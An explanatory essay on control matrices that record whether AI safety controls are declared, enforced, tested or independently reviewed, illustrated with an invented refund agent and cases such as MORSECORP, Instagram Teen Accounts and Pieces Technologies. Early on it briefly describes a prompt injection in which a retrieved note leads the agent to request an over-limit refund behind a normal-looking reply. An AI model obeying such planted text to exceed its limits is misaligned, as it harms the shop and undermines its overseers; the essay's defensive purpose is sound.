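# Control matrices for AI safety: recording which controls are declared, enforced, tested and independently reviewed

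## What a control matrix records

A control matrix is a table that lists an AI system's safety controls, one per row, and gives each a status backed by evidence. A safety control is a measure meant to prevent, limit, detect or stop harm from the system, such as a permission check, a monitor or an approval step. Developers (the companies that build or deploy AI systems) describe these controls in their policies and release documents. The matrix records whether each control has been running for months, went live last week or is still only planned, a difference that may not show in those documents.

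The word "control" comes from accounting and information security. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog of controls for federal information systems, defines a security control as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects a system and the information in it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may go live, adds the condition that the mechanism must sit outside the model's own judgment. A line in the model's prompt that forbids large refunds fails this condition because it has an effect only when the model follows it. The line can still have a row in a control matrix, but that row is unlikely to move past the lowest status.

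### An example system and four of its controls

An invented customer-support agent for online shops can serve as an example. A language model answers customers' messages, looks up their account data and issues refunds of up to $200 each through a payment tool. It passes larger claims to a member of staff. Srivastava describes a similar invented refund agent, and one scenario shows why such a system needs controls. A note among the documents the agent retrieves contains text that leads the model to request a refund above its limit. The reply to the customer looks normal, so anyone who graded the agent only on its replies would miss the problem.

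The payment server prevents oversized refunds by rejecting any request from the agent for more than $200. It limits the damage from mistaken refunds of $200 or less by stopping payments once the agent's refunds for the day reach a set total. A daily report helps its owner detect a run of odd requests by listing the refunds the agent attempted beside those the server paid. The human control is a member of staff who reads each claim over $200 and decides whether to pay it.

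These kinds of control overlap. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, sets out the rules federal agencies follow for their own controls in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO separates preventive controls, which avoid an unwanted event before it occurs, from detective controls, which discover and correct it afterwards, but says many activities can serve as either, depending on when and how an organization runs them. For example, comparing refund amounts with the limit before payment prevents a loss, while running the same comparison overnight on the previous day's payments only finds one. GAO asks managers to prioritize prevention where appropriate.

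Human controls are the easiest to overrate. Srivastava counts a human reviewer as a control only if that person has the information, time, competence, authority and independence to notice an error and override it. An employee who can see the amount of a claim but not the order history does not qualify, even with an "approve" button.

### The table and the people who read it

Each row of the matrix names a control and gives its status, the evidence for that status, its scope (the versions, tools and sessions it applies to), an owner and dates. Similar tables are routine in government purchasing. FedRAMP, the US program that vets cloud services for federal agencies, published one as a template for low-risk software, *System Security Plan (SSP) Appendix A* (2023). It lists well over a hundred controls by identifier and shows how much a provider has to do for each. For some controls, the provider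 only attests that the control exists, with no documentation or independent assessment. For others, the provider has to describe how it meets the control or falls short, and an independent assessor examines the answer. Incident response training and the requirement that assessors be independent need only an attestation, while penetration testing, a commissioned attempt to break into the system, requires a written description and an independent assessment.

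The documented entries also name the role responsible for the control, describe how it works, and give the assessment procedure and its result. A reader of the completed template can therefore see when two neighboring controls are supported by very different evidence, which is most of what a control matrix for AI safety needs to show.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, already publishes a control matrix specifically for AI, the AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives every control an identifier, a short specification and a list of things for an auditor to examine. The specification for control AIS-11 is a single line: "Establish security boundaries for agents." The list beneath it is much more useful. The auditor finds out whether the model can plan actions and call other software, inspects its refusal behavior and output filters,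 and checks the limitations stated in its model card, a document describing the model's purpose and shortcomings.

People read a control matrix for different reasons. Engineers on the refund agent look for controls they still have to build or measure. The manager who approves the release looks for controls backed only by a promise and decides whether the launch can go ahead without them. An online shop considering buying the agent wants to know what protects its money if the model is manipulated. Auditors use the evidence column to choose what to examine themselves, and a regulator may want to compare the matrix with what the developer has told the public. NIST lists similar readers for its catalog, including system engineers, procurement officials, the officials who authorize a system and the auditors who assess it.

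### Four statuses

The status column holds one of four words.

A control is marked as declared when the developer has said that it exists or will exist but has provided no evidence for it.

A control is enforced when it is on in the stated system and a mechanism applies it whether or not the model or a person chooses to comply. The label applies only to that system, so a check that runs only in the engineers' test environment is not enforced in the live product.

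A control is recorded as tested when someone has measured how well it works, under stated conditions and against a threshold set beforehand. The threshold has to come first because almost any result looks acceptable to a team that chooses it after seeing the results.

A control is independently reviewed when someone separate from the people who build and run it has examined the evidence and recorded a conclusion.

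The refund agent's control listed in the matrix as "refunds above the limit are blocked" shows how much these statuses differ. Each sentence in the table below is true of the agent once the control has reached the status beside it.

| Status | Question | What the developer can truthfully write |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Was it promised? | Our policy is that the agent must not issue refunds above $200. |
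| Enforced | Is it on? | In the live agent, refund requests go through a check on the payment server, set to reject amounts above $200 whatever the model writes. |
| Tested | Does it work? | We forced refund requests above $200 through the current version of the agent, and the result met the threshold we had fixed before the test. |
| Independently reviewed | Who else has checked? | A security team that neither built nor runs the check examined our test records and concluded that they support the result. |

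A control can have the same name whether it is declared, enforced, tested or independently reviewed. A shop that reads "refunds above the limit are blocked" in a brochure cannot tell what blocks them, or whether anything does. If the control is only declared, there may be no code behind it. If it is enforced, the check may still contain a mistake, such as treating an amount in cents as an amount in dollars. If it is tested, somebody has measured its effect, but that person may also have built the check and overlooked the same cases in both the design and the test. A separate reviewer has a better chance of noticing those cases, but may still miss them. As Srivastava puts it, independence qualifies evidence without making it correct.

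No standard prescribes these four terms, and other templates and methods use different categories. The Georgia Technology Authority has agencies sort controls into in place, partially in place, not in place and not applicable. FedRAMP's *System Security Plan (SSP) Moderate Baseline Template* has boxes for "planned" and "alternative implementation", and Srivastava proposes ordered levels from "present" to "verified". There is more agreement on the underlying distinctions than on the terms. NIST, for example, tells organizations to ask whether they have implemented their chosen controls or only have a plan to, and, separately, how much confidence they need that the controls are effective.

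Control matrices draw on several fields. Security auditing supplies the row for each control, with an owner and a pointer to evidence. Safety engineering supplies layered protection, which uses several barriers so that one failure does not lead directly to harm, and the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Safety cases are the reason to tie each piece of evidence to a particular claim instead of filing it under "safety". AI documentation adds the model card and its stated limitations. Srivastava combines many of the same elements but does not claim that this improves decisions, and leaves that question to future studies.

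### Good design and effective operation

To judge whether a control works, auditors assess its design and its operation separately. They ask whether the control would achieve its purpose if it ran exactly as intended, and whether it ran that way over some period.

The refund limit can fail in its design or in its operation. Suppose a customer requests three refunds of $150 for one order. The server compares each refund separately with the $200 limit, approves all three and pays out $450. GAO calls this a deficiency in design, because the control operates as designed but does not achieve its objective of limiting the shop's losses. Now suppose the engineers change the check to add up all refunds on an order, but someone switches it off during a payment outage and forgets about it for a weekend. This is a deficiency in operation, since the design is now sound. GAO also counts it as a deficiency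 in operation when the person who performs a control lacks the authority or competence to do it properly, which is a common way for human approval to fail.

GAO has managers judge a control's operation by determining whether people or systems applied it as designed and at the relevant times during the period, how consistently they applied it, and by what means. If an organization used substantially different controls at different times in the period, managers evaluate each one separately. This rule matters for AI systems because their developers change them often. If the developer of the refund agent replaced the payment check in April, the records from January to June cover two controls, and good results for the old check are little evidence that the new one works.

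Auditors of US public companies make the same distinction. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for these auditors, they test a control's design and operation separately. The PCAOB also ranks the methods of testing, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. For the payment check, these would mean asking the engineer in charge, watching a request go through, reading the server's logs, and sending a $500 request to see what happens. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Testing over a longer period gives more evidence, and so does testing closer to the date of the assessment, so an auditor has to balance the two.

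Most people who buy software meet this distinction in a SOC 2 report. SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a family of examinations that accountants carry out under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses a service provider's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022), and gives an opinion on whether the controls also operated effectively throughout it. The Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, so a reader can see the evidence for the opinion (*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022).

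In the Cloud Security Alliance's example of a Type 2 test, the auditor samples employees who left during the period and confirms that the company revoked their access and recorded the step. A Type 1 auditor could establish that the company had a sensible procedure for departing staff on a given date, such as March 1, but it would take a Type 2 test to check whether anyone followed it in May.

For the refund agent, a Type 1 report could support the view that the payment check was well designed on the day the auditor looked. A Type 2 report could add that the check ran on a sample of refunds from January to June. If nobody requested more than $200 in those months, the check would still not count as "tested" in the sense used here, because the sample would include no large request for it to block. Forcing large requests for an afternoon tests the blocking directly, but only on one day. Each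 row in the matrix therefore needs dates as well as a status.

A report's name also reveals little about its contents or the quality of the audit. On its page *System and Organization Controls*, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a vendor of SOC compliance services. A more common problem is that a report may not cover the relevant systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines tell auditors to obtain a model provider's SOC 2 Type 2 report, if there is one, and confirm that the examination covered the training environments, the data pipelines and the infrastructure that runs the model. A developer could hold a clean report on its office network and staff accounts even though no auditor has ever examined the check that stops a $500 refund.

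## How a declared control comes to be reported as a working one

An assurance is overstated when it leads readers to assume that a control has a higher status than the evidence supports, as the refund agent's brochure can. This happens in a few recurring ways, most of them ordinary office habits.

### Six routes to overstated assurance

Engineers often write plans in the present tense. "The payment server rejects refunds above $200" is a normal sentence in a design document, even if nobody will build the check until March. A colleague who copies it into a brochure in February unknowingly tells customers something false. The US Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), which scores contractors' cybersecurity, counts a requirement as "not implemented" if it exists only in a plan of action. The same applies to a new login system that has reached 75% of its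 planned roll-out.

A written policy can be mistaken for a mechanism that enforces it, because the two are often described in the same words. If the refund agent's prompt forbids large refunds, the person filling in the matrix may record that instruction as an enforced limit, although the model can act against it. Similarly, a handbook that tells staff to read every claim over $200 doesn't prove that they do. The federal rule for defense contractors in force in June 2026, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, bars assessors from accepting drafts, working papers or unapproved policies as evidence. An approved policy is better evidence of what managers intend, but on its own it supports only a rating of "declared".

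Teams that grade their own controls make many small judgments, and each one can go in their favor. Suppose the refund agent can pay customers by card, by bank transfer or in store credit, and the server checks the amount only for cards and transfers. The engineer who built the check may record it as enforced because they expect to add store credit soon, while someone outside the team would have given it a lower grade. The Department of Defense assigns "Low" confidence to every contractor's self-assessment solely because the contractor produced the score. Confidence rises to "Medium" when trained department staff review the contractor's security plan, and to "High" when they also check that the contractor has done what the plan describes.

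A metric can mislead when it is reported without its definition. "The agent's refunds are 99.9% accurate" could mean that the amount matched the order or that the customer was entitled to the money, and the two figures may differ widely. The team that calculated the number knows which was measured, but a shop owner who sees it in a brochure has to guess, and may well assume the more demanding meaning.

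Controls can also weaken or stop working after their developer has announced them. The refund agent's developer may add a second payment provider whose requests never reach the old server, or remove the check while repairing something else. The announcement stays online because no one is responsible for removing it. Formal scoring can also hide such problems. The Department of Defense lets a contractor count a requirement as implemented during a "temporary deficiency", for example when an encryption module loses its validation after a software patch. The contractor needs a plan that shows progress towards a repair, but there is no standard limit on how long the deficiency may last.

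Finally, caveats drop out as people summarize. An engineer might write, "In the web chat, the server blocked every oversized refund we tried. We did not test store credit." On the release manager's slide this becomes "oversized refunds: all blocked", and in the brochure "refunds above the limit are blocked". Each writer had less room than the last and kept what looked most important. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* requires contractors to file one summary score, such as 95 out of 110, without the value for each requirement, so an official cannot tell from the score which protections are missing.

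Careful people acting in good faith can write a plan in the present tense, mistake a policy for a mechanism, forget an old announcement or shorten a summary too far. A generous score or an undefined metric can also be honest, but the people who produce it often benefit from a flattering result, and an outsider who sees only the number cannot tell optimism from deceit. It is easier to blame a company that knows its claim is overstated and leaves it in place.

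### MORSECORP's score of 104

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force. Under the contracts, it had to implement all 110 requirements in a NIST list for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. From November 2020, contractors also had to file a score for how much of the list they had implemented. The case concerns ordinary cybersecurity, not AI, but its figures are public and the company has admitted them.

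The scale runs from 110 down to -203. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for every requirement it has not implemented. It loses five points if the gap could let an attacker exploit the network or remove protected data on a large scale, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. For instance, it loses five points for failing to restrict access to authorized users, and one for failing to prevent the reuse of old user identifiers. Forty-two of the requirements have a fixed deduction of five points, so a contractor that missed only those would score -100. Partial work earns partial credit on only two requirements, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and encryption.

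MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104, deducting six points, which could mean as few as two missing requirements. Eighteen months later, a consultant scored it at -142, a deduction of 252 points out of a possible 313. The consultant told the company that it had implemented about 22% of the 110 requirements, or roughly 24, and that the others were missing or incomplete. The dates below come from the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the company.

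| Date | Event | Score on file with the government |
|---|---|---|
| January 21, 2021 | MORSECORP files its own score | 104 |
| July 27, 2022 | The consultant reports -142 to MORSECORP | 104 |
| January 19, 2023 | A whistleblower sues | 104 |
| March 9, 2023 | The government serves a subpoena | 104 |
| June 15, 2023 | MORSECORP files a third party's score | 57 |
| October 2023 | MORSECORP files a new third-party score | 82 |
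| May 2024 | MORSECORP files a new third-party score | 110 |

MORSECORP hired the consultant itself, yet it left its score of 104 on file for 323 days after hearing the consultant's result. The whistleblower was the company's own head of security, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case under the False Claims Act, the US law against false claims for government money. The whistleblower's share was $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as the first settlement under the Act based on a defense contractor's failure to update its own score after receiving a lower one from an outside party.

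It is less clear how MORSECORP arrived at the 104. The company accepted responsibility for the scores, the dates and the missing controls. The government also contended that the company knew it was out of compliance when it asked to be paid, but the company did not admit this. Some of the 246-point gap may have arisen because controls lapsed in the eighteen months between the two assessments. Some may reflect missing paperwork, since 28 of the 72 plans of action that the consultant proposed dealt only with documentation. One admitted fact does point to a hasty self-assessment. Contractors have to score themselves by reviewing their written security plans, and the company lacked a consolidated plan for each of its systems until January 21, 2021, the day it filed the 104.

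A control matrix would have given the government a row for each requirement instead of one number. In January 2021 every row would have belonged at "declared", because the government had only the company's word. After July 2022, about 24 rows could have moved up to "enforced", provided the consultant had seen a mechanism applying each control in the live systems. The other 86 or so would have stayed at "declared", each with a plan and a due date. The consultant's work would not have made those remaining rows "independently reviewed" in any sense a buyer could rely on, because the consultant would have recorded their controls as absent or unfinished.

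From January 2018 to September 2022, an outside company hosted MORSECORP's email, and MORSECORP did not make sure that the host met the required security standard. Naming the host in the scope column of a row for email security would also have exposed this gap, because the row's evidence column would have been empty.

### Meta's safety tools for teenagers

MORSECORP's score went to officials who could issue a subpoena. Few people who read a company's public announcements have that power, so outsiders have to test the product themselves. Meta, which owns Instagram, has a web page with 53 entries on tools for teenagers and their parents. Many of the tools belong to Teen Accounts, a set of default protections for young users that Meta introduced in September 2024 to give parents "peace of mind". Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook director turned whistleblower, worked through the list with Cybersecurity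 for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They and several child-safety groups published the results in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

The testers excluded four entries that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons, which left 47. For each one, they wrote a scenario specifying when the tool should act, the kind of account involved and the response they expected. They created test accounts to represent a teenager, a supervising parent, and an adult or teenager with bad intentions. The teenage accounts kept all their default settings, and the testers tried them just after creating them and again two weeks later. Béjar ran a first round in March 2025, and he and the researchers ran a second in June and July. They used iPhones with the latest version of Instagram and recorded their screens.

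| Rating | Meaning | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes | 30 | 64% |
| Yellow | Worked, but with at least one serious limitation | 9 | 19% |
| Green | Worked effectively and as described | 8 | 17% |

Fairplay splits the 30 tools in the red group into nine that the testers could not trigger, which appear to have been discontinued, and 20 that were easy to evade. That leaves one tool unaccounted for. The omission hardly affects the overall result, but a matrix with one row per tool would have shown which tool was missing.

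The rating scale also combines two judgments, whether a tool worked as announced and whether it was well designed. A tool that did exactly what Meta had announced could still be rated yellow because users had to find it and switch it on, or because it reduced harm without preventing it. The 17% is therefore the share of tools that both worked as described and met the testers' standard for good design, so the other 83% may include tools that worked as announced. The testers did not measure how often teenagers come to harm on Instagram.

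Several of the failures were clear without any scale. Meta had claimed that adults could not message users of Teen Accounts who did not follow them, but in March 2025 an adult test account did so. Meta appears to have fixed the fault later, though the testers saw no sign that it had blocked those contacts or deleted the conversations. A tool for blocking any new accounts a harasser created did not work either. Meta's page still listed "Take a Break", an older feature that the company had discontinued. The page is a list of press releases and does not show which tools still exist. According to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*, Béjar told the press that most of the tools were "ineffective, unmaintained, quietly changed, or removed". Of the six routes, decay fits this case best.

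Meta rejected the findings, saying that the report misrepresents its efforts on teen safety, according to a news story that TribLive carried. *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*, from tech360.tv, reports that Meta also called the results erroneous and misleading. The groups behind the report also campaign for new laws on both sides of the Atlantic, although Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the section that calls for them. The scenarios and recordings let readers judge the dispute over each tool separately, without having to trust either side. Results for other companies make the report's overall findings more plausible. On MediaWell, a Social Science Research Council site, researchers describe a follow-up study of four platforms in which 51 of 86 advertised child-safety features were broken, buried in settings or missing.

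Fairplay's press release, *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025), dropped a caveat from the campaigners' own findings. It shortened "no longer available or ineffective" to "ineffective", and rounded 64% to "two-thirds". Nobody gains much from these changes, which suggests how easily they happen. But the missing caveat matters to anyone who has to act on the finding, because an engineer can repair a broken tool, while someone must first decide whether to bring back a discontinued one.

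Before the tests, the row for the limit on messages from adults would have read "declared", as far as the public could tell, because Meta had announced the limit without publishing evidence for it. After the March result, the row would still have read "declared", with the date, app version and failed test in the evidence column. Once Meta had repaired the fault and could show that the check was on for all Teen Accounts, the row could have moved up to "enforced", with the old failure still on record. The row for "Take a Break" would have needed an end date. The eight green tools have the best case for "tested" because the testers wrote down the expected response before they started, but that case covers only the accounts and app versions they used.

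Even if the limit had been repaired and worked as designed, strangers could still have messaged some teenagers. Instagram encourages teenagers to follow adults they do not know, and adults may message teenagers who follow them. The refund server has a similar gap, since it approves three payments of $150 because each is below $200. A row called "strangers cannot message teenagers" would therefore overstate the control even after a successful test. An accurate name would be "adults cannot message teenagers who do not follow them".

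### The error rate claimed by Pieces Technologies

Vague wording is harder to spot when the claim is a number. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. Such software sometimes produces incorrect or misleading statements, which the industry calls hallucinations. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time.

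Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the company and announced a settlement in September 2024. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), his office called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety. The announcement gives good reason to doubt the claimed rate, but it does not provide a corrected one or explain how investigators reached their view.

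The company's own publications show how much depended on definitions. In an August 2023 press release marking its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) gave a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", or 1 per 1,000. A summary line at the top of the release gave the rate as "<.001", with no percent sign. Read as a fraction, this is the same rate. Read as a percentage, it is 1 per 100,000, which is a hundred times lower and is the rate to which the state later objected. Over a million summaries, the limit would be 1,000 severe hallucinations on the first reading and ten on the second.

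The chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was improving rapidly and that the company was on track for less than one error in a million summaries, so the advertised rate need not have come from a misplaced percent sign. Still, a hospital could not have checked either figure from the release. Pieces did not define "severe", say who had looked for errors, or give the number of summaries they had read. It credited the low rate partly to human supervision, without explaining whether it counted errors before or after people had corrected them. Besides the severe rate, Pieces later advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That equals 1 per 100,000, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether a critical error is worse than a severe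 one.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its rate accurately. According to its reply in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Paxton's announcement misrepresented the agreement, which dealt only with the reporting of hallucination rates and did not mention safety. The company also said that it had used an independently developed system for classifying errors by severity, and that no industry-wide system existed for summaries of this kind. Researchers were still proposing such systems in May 2025, when *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) presented one for medical text summaries. The lack of a standard is a fair defense against the charge of choosing the wrong definition, but a weaker one for leaving the definition out,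 because readers need it more when every company can choose its own.

The settlement carried no fine, and its main remedy resembles what a control matrix would require. For five years, whenever Pieces uses such a metric in marketing, it must either explain what the metric means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

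In a matrix, the error rate would have gone in the evidence column, because a rate is a result and doesn't prevent errors. The controls were the checks that kept bad summaries away from staff. In 2023 Pieces mentioned human supervision and "adversarial AI", but didn't describe how either worked or say whether both applied to every summary. The public evidence therefore supported only "declared" for these checks, even though the product was live and the claim included a precise number. For "enforced", Pieces would have needed to show that no summary could reach a nurse without passing through the checks. For "tested", it would also have needed to define a severe error, set a threshold in advance, and state how many summaries reviewers had read for a named version of the software. If Pieces held such records, its own staff could have marked the row "tested", while a hospital that had seen only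 the brochure would have had to mark it "declared".

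## Setting up the matrix: status definitions, row fields and expiry dates

Two engineers can give the same half-built refund check different statuses, one because the code exists and the other because customers can still get around it. A developer has to decide how to classify such cases before anyone fills in a row. Several organizations have published status scales, but they disagree about what deserves credit.

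### Published scales

The control assurance ladder in R-BED (Srivastava, November 2026) is the scale closest to the four statuses used here. A control reaches a level only if it has also reached every level below it.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| L0 Present | The control exists, and someone has recorded it. |
| L1 Designed | A reviewer has confirmed that the control works outside the model's judgment, that the model has no way around it, and that it fails safe. (A refund check that breaks should stop payments, not let them through.) |
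| L2 Observed | The control's measured effect meets thresholds that the team fixed in advance. |
| L3 Verified | An independent party has verified the measurements. |

A control that misses its threshold when measured stays at L1. "Declared" ranks below L0, because L0 assumes that the control exists, while a developer can declare a control that nobody has built. L1 is the closest level to "enforced", but it is not an exact match, because a reviewer can approve a design that is not yet running in the live product.

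Srivastava uses a separate scale to grade the independence of whoever produced the evidence. I0 is the team that builds or runs the system, I1 is another team in the same reporting line, I2 is an independent function inside the company with its own reporting line, and I3 is an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. The scales are separate because a tester's independence does not determine the quality of the test. Only L3, the highest level, requires I2 or I3, so a team that measures its own control cannot get past L2.

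R-BED is one author's proposal, and nobody has validated it empirically. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that trained reviewers who grade the same record will agree on the status of its evidence more often than they would by chance. A useful scale would have to meet at least that standard. A developer who uses the scale could have two people grade the same twenty rows separately and check how often they differ.

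The US defense rule that produced MORSECORP's score is much blunter. Under the eCFR text, an assessor finds each requirement "met", "not met" or "not applicable", and "met" means that final evidence satisfies every applicable objective. Two exceptions earn partial credit, for practical reasons. Companies usually give multi-factor authentication first to remote users and administrators, who are few and whose accounts matter most, so a half-finished roll-out already removes much of the risk and loses three points instead of five. Nearly every other requirement is all-or-nothing, which is harsh on companies but leaves little room for generous grading.

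Other scales give credit for documentation. NIST's *Security Maturity Levels*, from a review program that NIST has since archived, sets out five levels: policy, procedures, implementation, test and integration. A control must meet them in order, so if an organization runs a control without a written policy for it, the control attains no level.

HITRUST, a company that certifies how organizations protect sensitive information, adapted NIST's levels and replaced their strict order with weights. *Evaluating Control Maturity Using the HITRUST Approach* (HITRUST, 2020) gives 15 points for policy, 20 for procedure, 40 for implementation, 10 for measuring the control and 15 for managing it, which means acting on the measurements. In one example, a hospital requires encryption on every portable device, so it gets full marks for policy. It gets three quarters of the marks for procedure and implementation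 because some researchers resisted encrypting their Mac laptops. Its software can report which devices are encrypted, but the executives lost interest once the Windows project was finished, so it gets a quarter of the marks for measurement and none for management. HITRUST gives the total as 62.25, but the figures add up to 62.5.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes a list of recommended security measures, uses four columns in its self-assessment tool. According to CIS's *Current Assessment*, users grade the extent to which a policy covers each measure, they have implemented it, software rather than people enforces it, and managers receive reports on it. For example, an informal policy scores 25% and an approved written policy scores 100%. The tool then averages the four columns into one score.

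Two cases show how much the choice of scale matters. In one, the refund agent's developer has an approved policy and a written procedure for blocking large refunds but has not built the check. In the other, the check runs in the live agent, but nobody has written a policy or procedure for it, measured it or reported on it to managers.

| Scale | Policy and procedure, no check | Working check, no paperwork |
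|---|---|---|
| NIST | Level 2 of 5 | No level |
| HITRUST | 35 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| CIS | 25% | 50% |
| US defense rule | Not met | Met, if the evidence satisfies every objective |
| R-BED | Below L0 | L0, or L1 after a design review |

NIST's order ranks the unbuilt check above the working one, and HITRUST's weights separate them by only five points. This makes some sense because a check without a policy may disappear when the engineer who wrote it leaves and nobody else knows it is supposed to exist. But a shop that wants to know whether it can lose $500 tonight needs to tell these two cases apart, and scores of 35 and 40 look almost the same.

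### One ladder or separate columns

A single scale of status levels is easy to read, and a release manager with sixty rows can sort them and start with the lowest. CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025) describes a five-level scale, from "ad hoc" to "optimized", that auditors use to rate whole security programs at US federal agencies. A strict scale also makes it harder for a team to advertise its best result, since no control can reach a high level while it fails a lower one.

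Controls do not always gain evidence in order. Engineers may run hundreds of oversized requests through the refund check in a trial environment and then learn that the release has slipped by a month, so the check has passed its test but is not switched on. Or an outside consultant may review and approve the design of the daily refund report although nobody has tested whether the report would reveal a run of odd requests. If each status requires all the lower ones, both controls fall to the level below the gap, and the reader cannot see the work done above it. If the rule is looser, somebody enters the highest status that seems to fit, and a check that is switched off appears as "tested".

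A ladder can also rank qualities that have little to do with each other. HITRUST's *Control Maturity Scoring Rubric* (2023) grades how an organization measures its controls. An organization can earn 75% of the marks if the team that runs a control tracks a figure over time against a set target, but at most 50% if an independent group takes the measurements without such a target. Either order is defensible, but someone who sees only "50%" cannot tell whether independence or a target was missing.

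Giving each answer its own column avoids these problems, but the matrix takes longer to read and a salesperson can more easily quote only the favorable cells. Averaging the columns loses the benefit of separating them. CIS's tool averages them, so a developer with an approved policy and nothing else gets 25%.

It is better to keep separate columns for "enforced", "tested" and "independently reviewed", and to work out the single status from them by a fixed rule. "Declared" needs no column, because every control in the matrix has at least that status. A control's status is the last of the three columns that has a "yes" in it and in every column before it, or "declared" if there is no "yes" under "enforced". The row for the check from the delayed release would then show "tested: yes, in the trial environment" and "enforced: no", with the status "declared". A buyer who reads only the status is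 not misled, and an engineer who reads the whole row knows that the test records exist.

Without the rule, people will combine the entries in their own way. In FedRAMP's template, cloud providers can tick every status box that applies. A provider can tick both "partially implemented" and "planned" for the same control, and the reader has to find out from the description which part is running.

### Partial, unknown and not applicable

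"Partial" leaves the most room for generous grading. HITRUST's *Assessment Handbook* (2026) expresses it as a percentage. For example, a policy that covers three of four business units scores 75%. Under the 2023 rubric, a score of 90% or more earns full points.

This works tolerably when the units carry similar risks and nobody is looking for the weakest one, but the refund agent doesn't meet those conditions. Suppose 92% of refunds go out by card or bank transfer, which the server checks, and 8% as store credit, which it doesn't. HITRUST lets assessors weight a score by the number of transactions if they give a reason. The check would then score 92% and count as fully compliant, even though a customer could get an oversized refund by asking for store credit.

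A control matrix is safer without the word "partial". Instead, the person filling in the row narrows the claim until the answer is yes or no, and puts the rest in a separate row. The percentage of the activity that the "yes" covers is still worth recording in the scope column.

"Unknown" means that nobody has looked or that the evidence is too weak to decide either way. "No" means that somebody looked and the control failed or was off. R-BED makes the same distinction between "unresolved" and "refuted", and Srivastava insists that unresolved does not mean safe. The owner needs to know which status applies because a failed control needs a repair, while an unexamined one needs a test. Some scales omit "unknown". The policy column in CIS's tool, for example, offers only six choices, from "no policy" to "not applicable", so a user who does not know has to guess.

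People are tempted to mark items "not applicable" because it usually helps the score. CIS leaves these items out of the average. If three measures score 100, 50 and 0, marking the zero "not applicable" raises the average from 50% to 75%. The defense rule goes further and treats "not applicable" the same as "met".

HITRUST's handbook has the most useful restrictions on marking a requirement not applicable. The organization has to explain why the requirement doesn't apply, and the explanation has to be consistent with its other answers in the assessment. It cannot argue that the event has never happened, so the refund agent's developer could not mark the $200 limit not applicable just because no customer has asked for more. It also usually cannot argue that a supplier, such as MORSECORP's outside email host, handles the matter, because the supplier's control can fail too.

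Banning something is also not enough to mark its controls "not applicable". HITRUST's 2020 guide says assessors cannot skip the wireless requirements when an organization prohibits wireless access points, because somebody could install one without the organization's knowledge. Similarly, under Department of Defense rules, companies that forbid remote access lose no points for lacking remote-access controls, but they need a policy and a procedure to keep anyone from switching it on by accident. For the refund agent, "store credit: not applicable, the agent cannot issue it" is a fair entry only if something stops the agent from issuing it, and that safeguard should have its own row.

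### The fields of a row

Srivastava's register of evidence has more than a dozen fields. Eight are enough for a matrix that people will keep up to date: claim, scope, configuration, owner, evidence, date, expiry and limitation. The matrix also needs the status and its three columns.

Each row starts with a claim that a test could prove false. "We have robust safeguards against refund abuse" fails because no single event would contradict it. The Cloud Security Alliance's "Establish security boundaries for agents" is an instruction rather than a claim, though it makes a good heading for a group of rows. Srivastava gives an example that qualifies, which is that a server-side check rejects over-limit refunds regardless of model content. One completed refund over the limit, such as $201, would disprove it.

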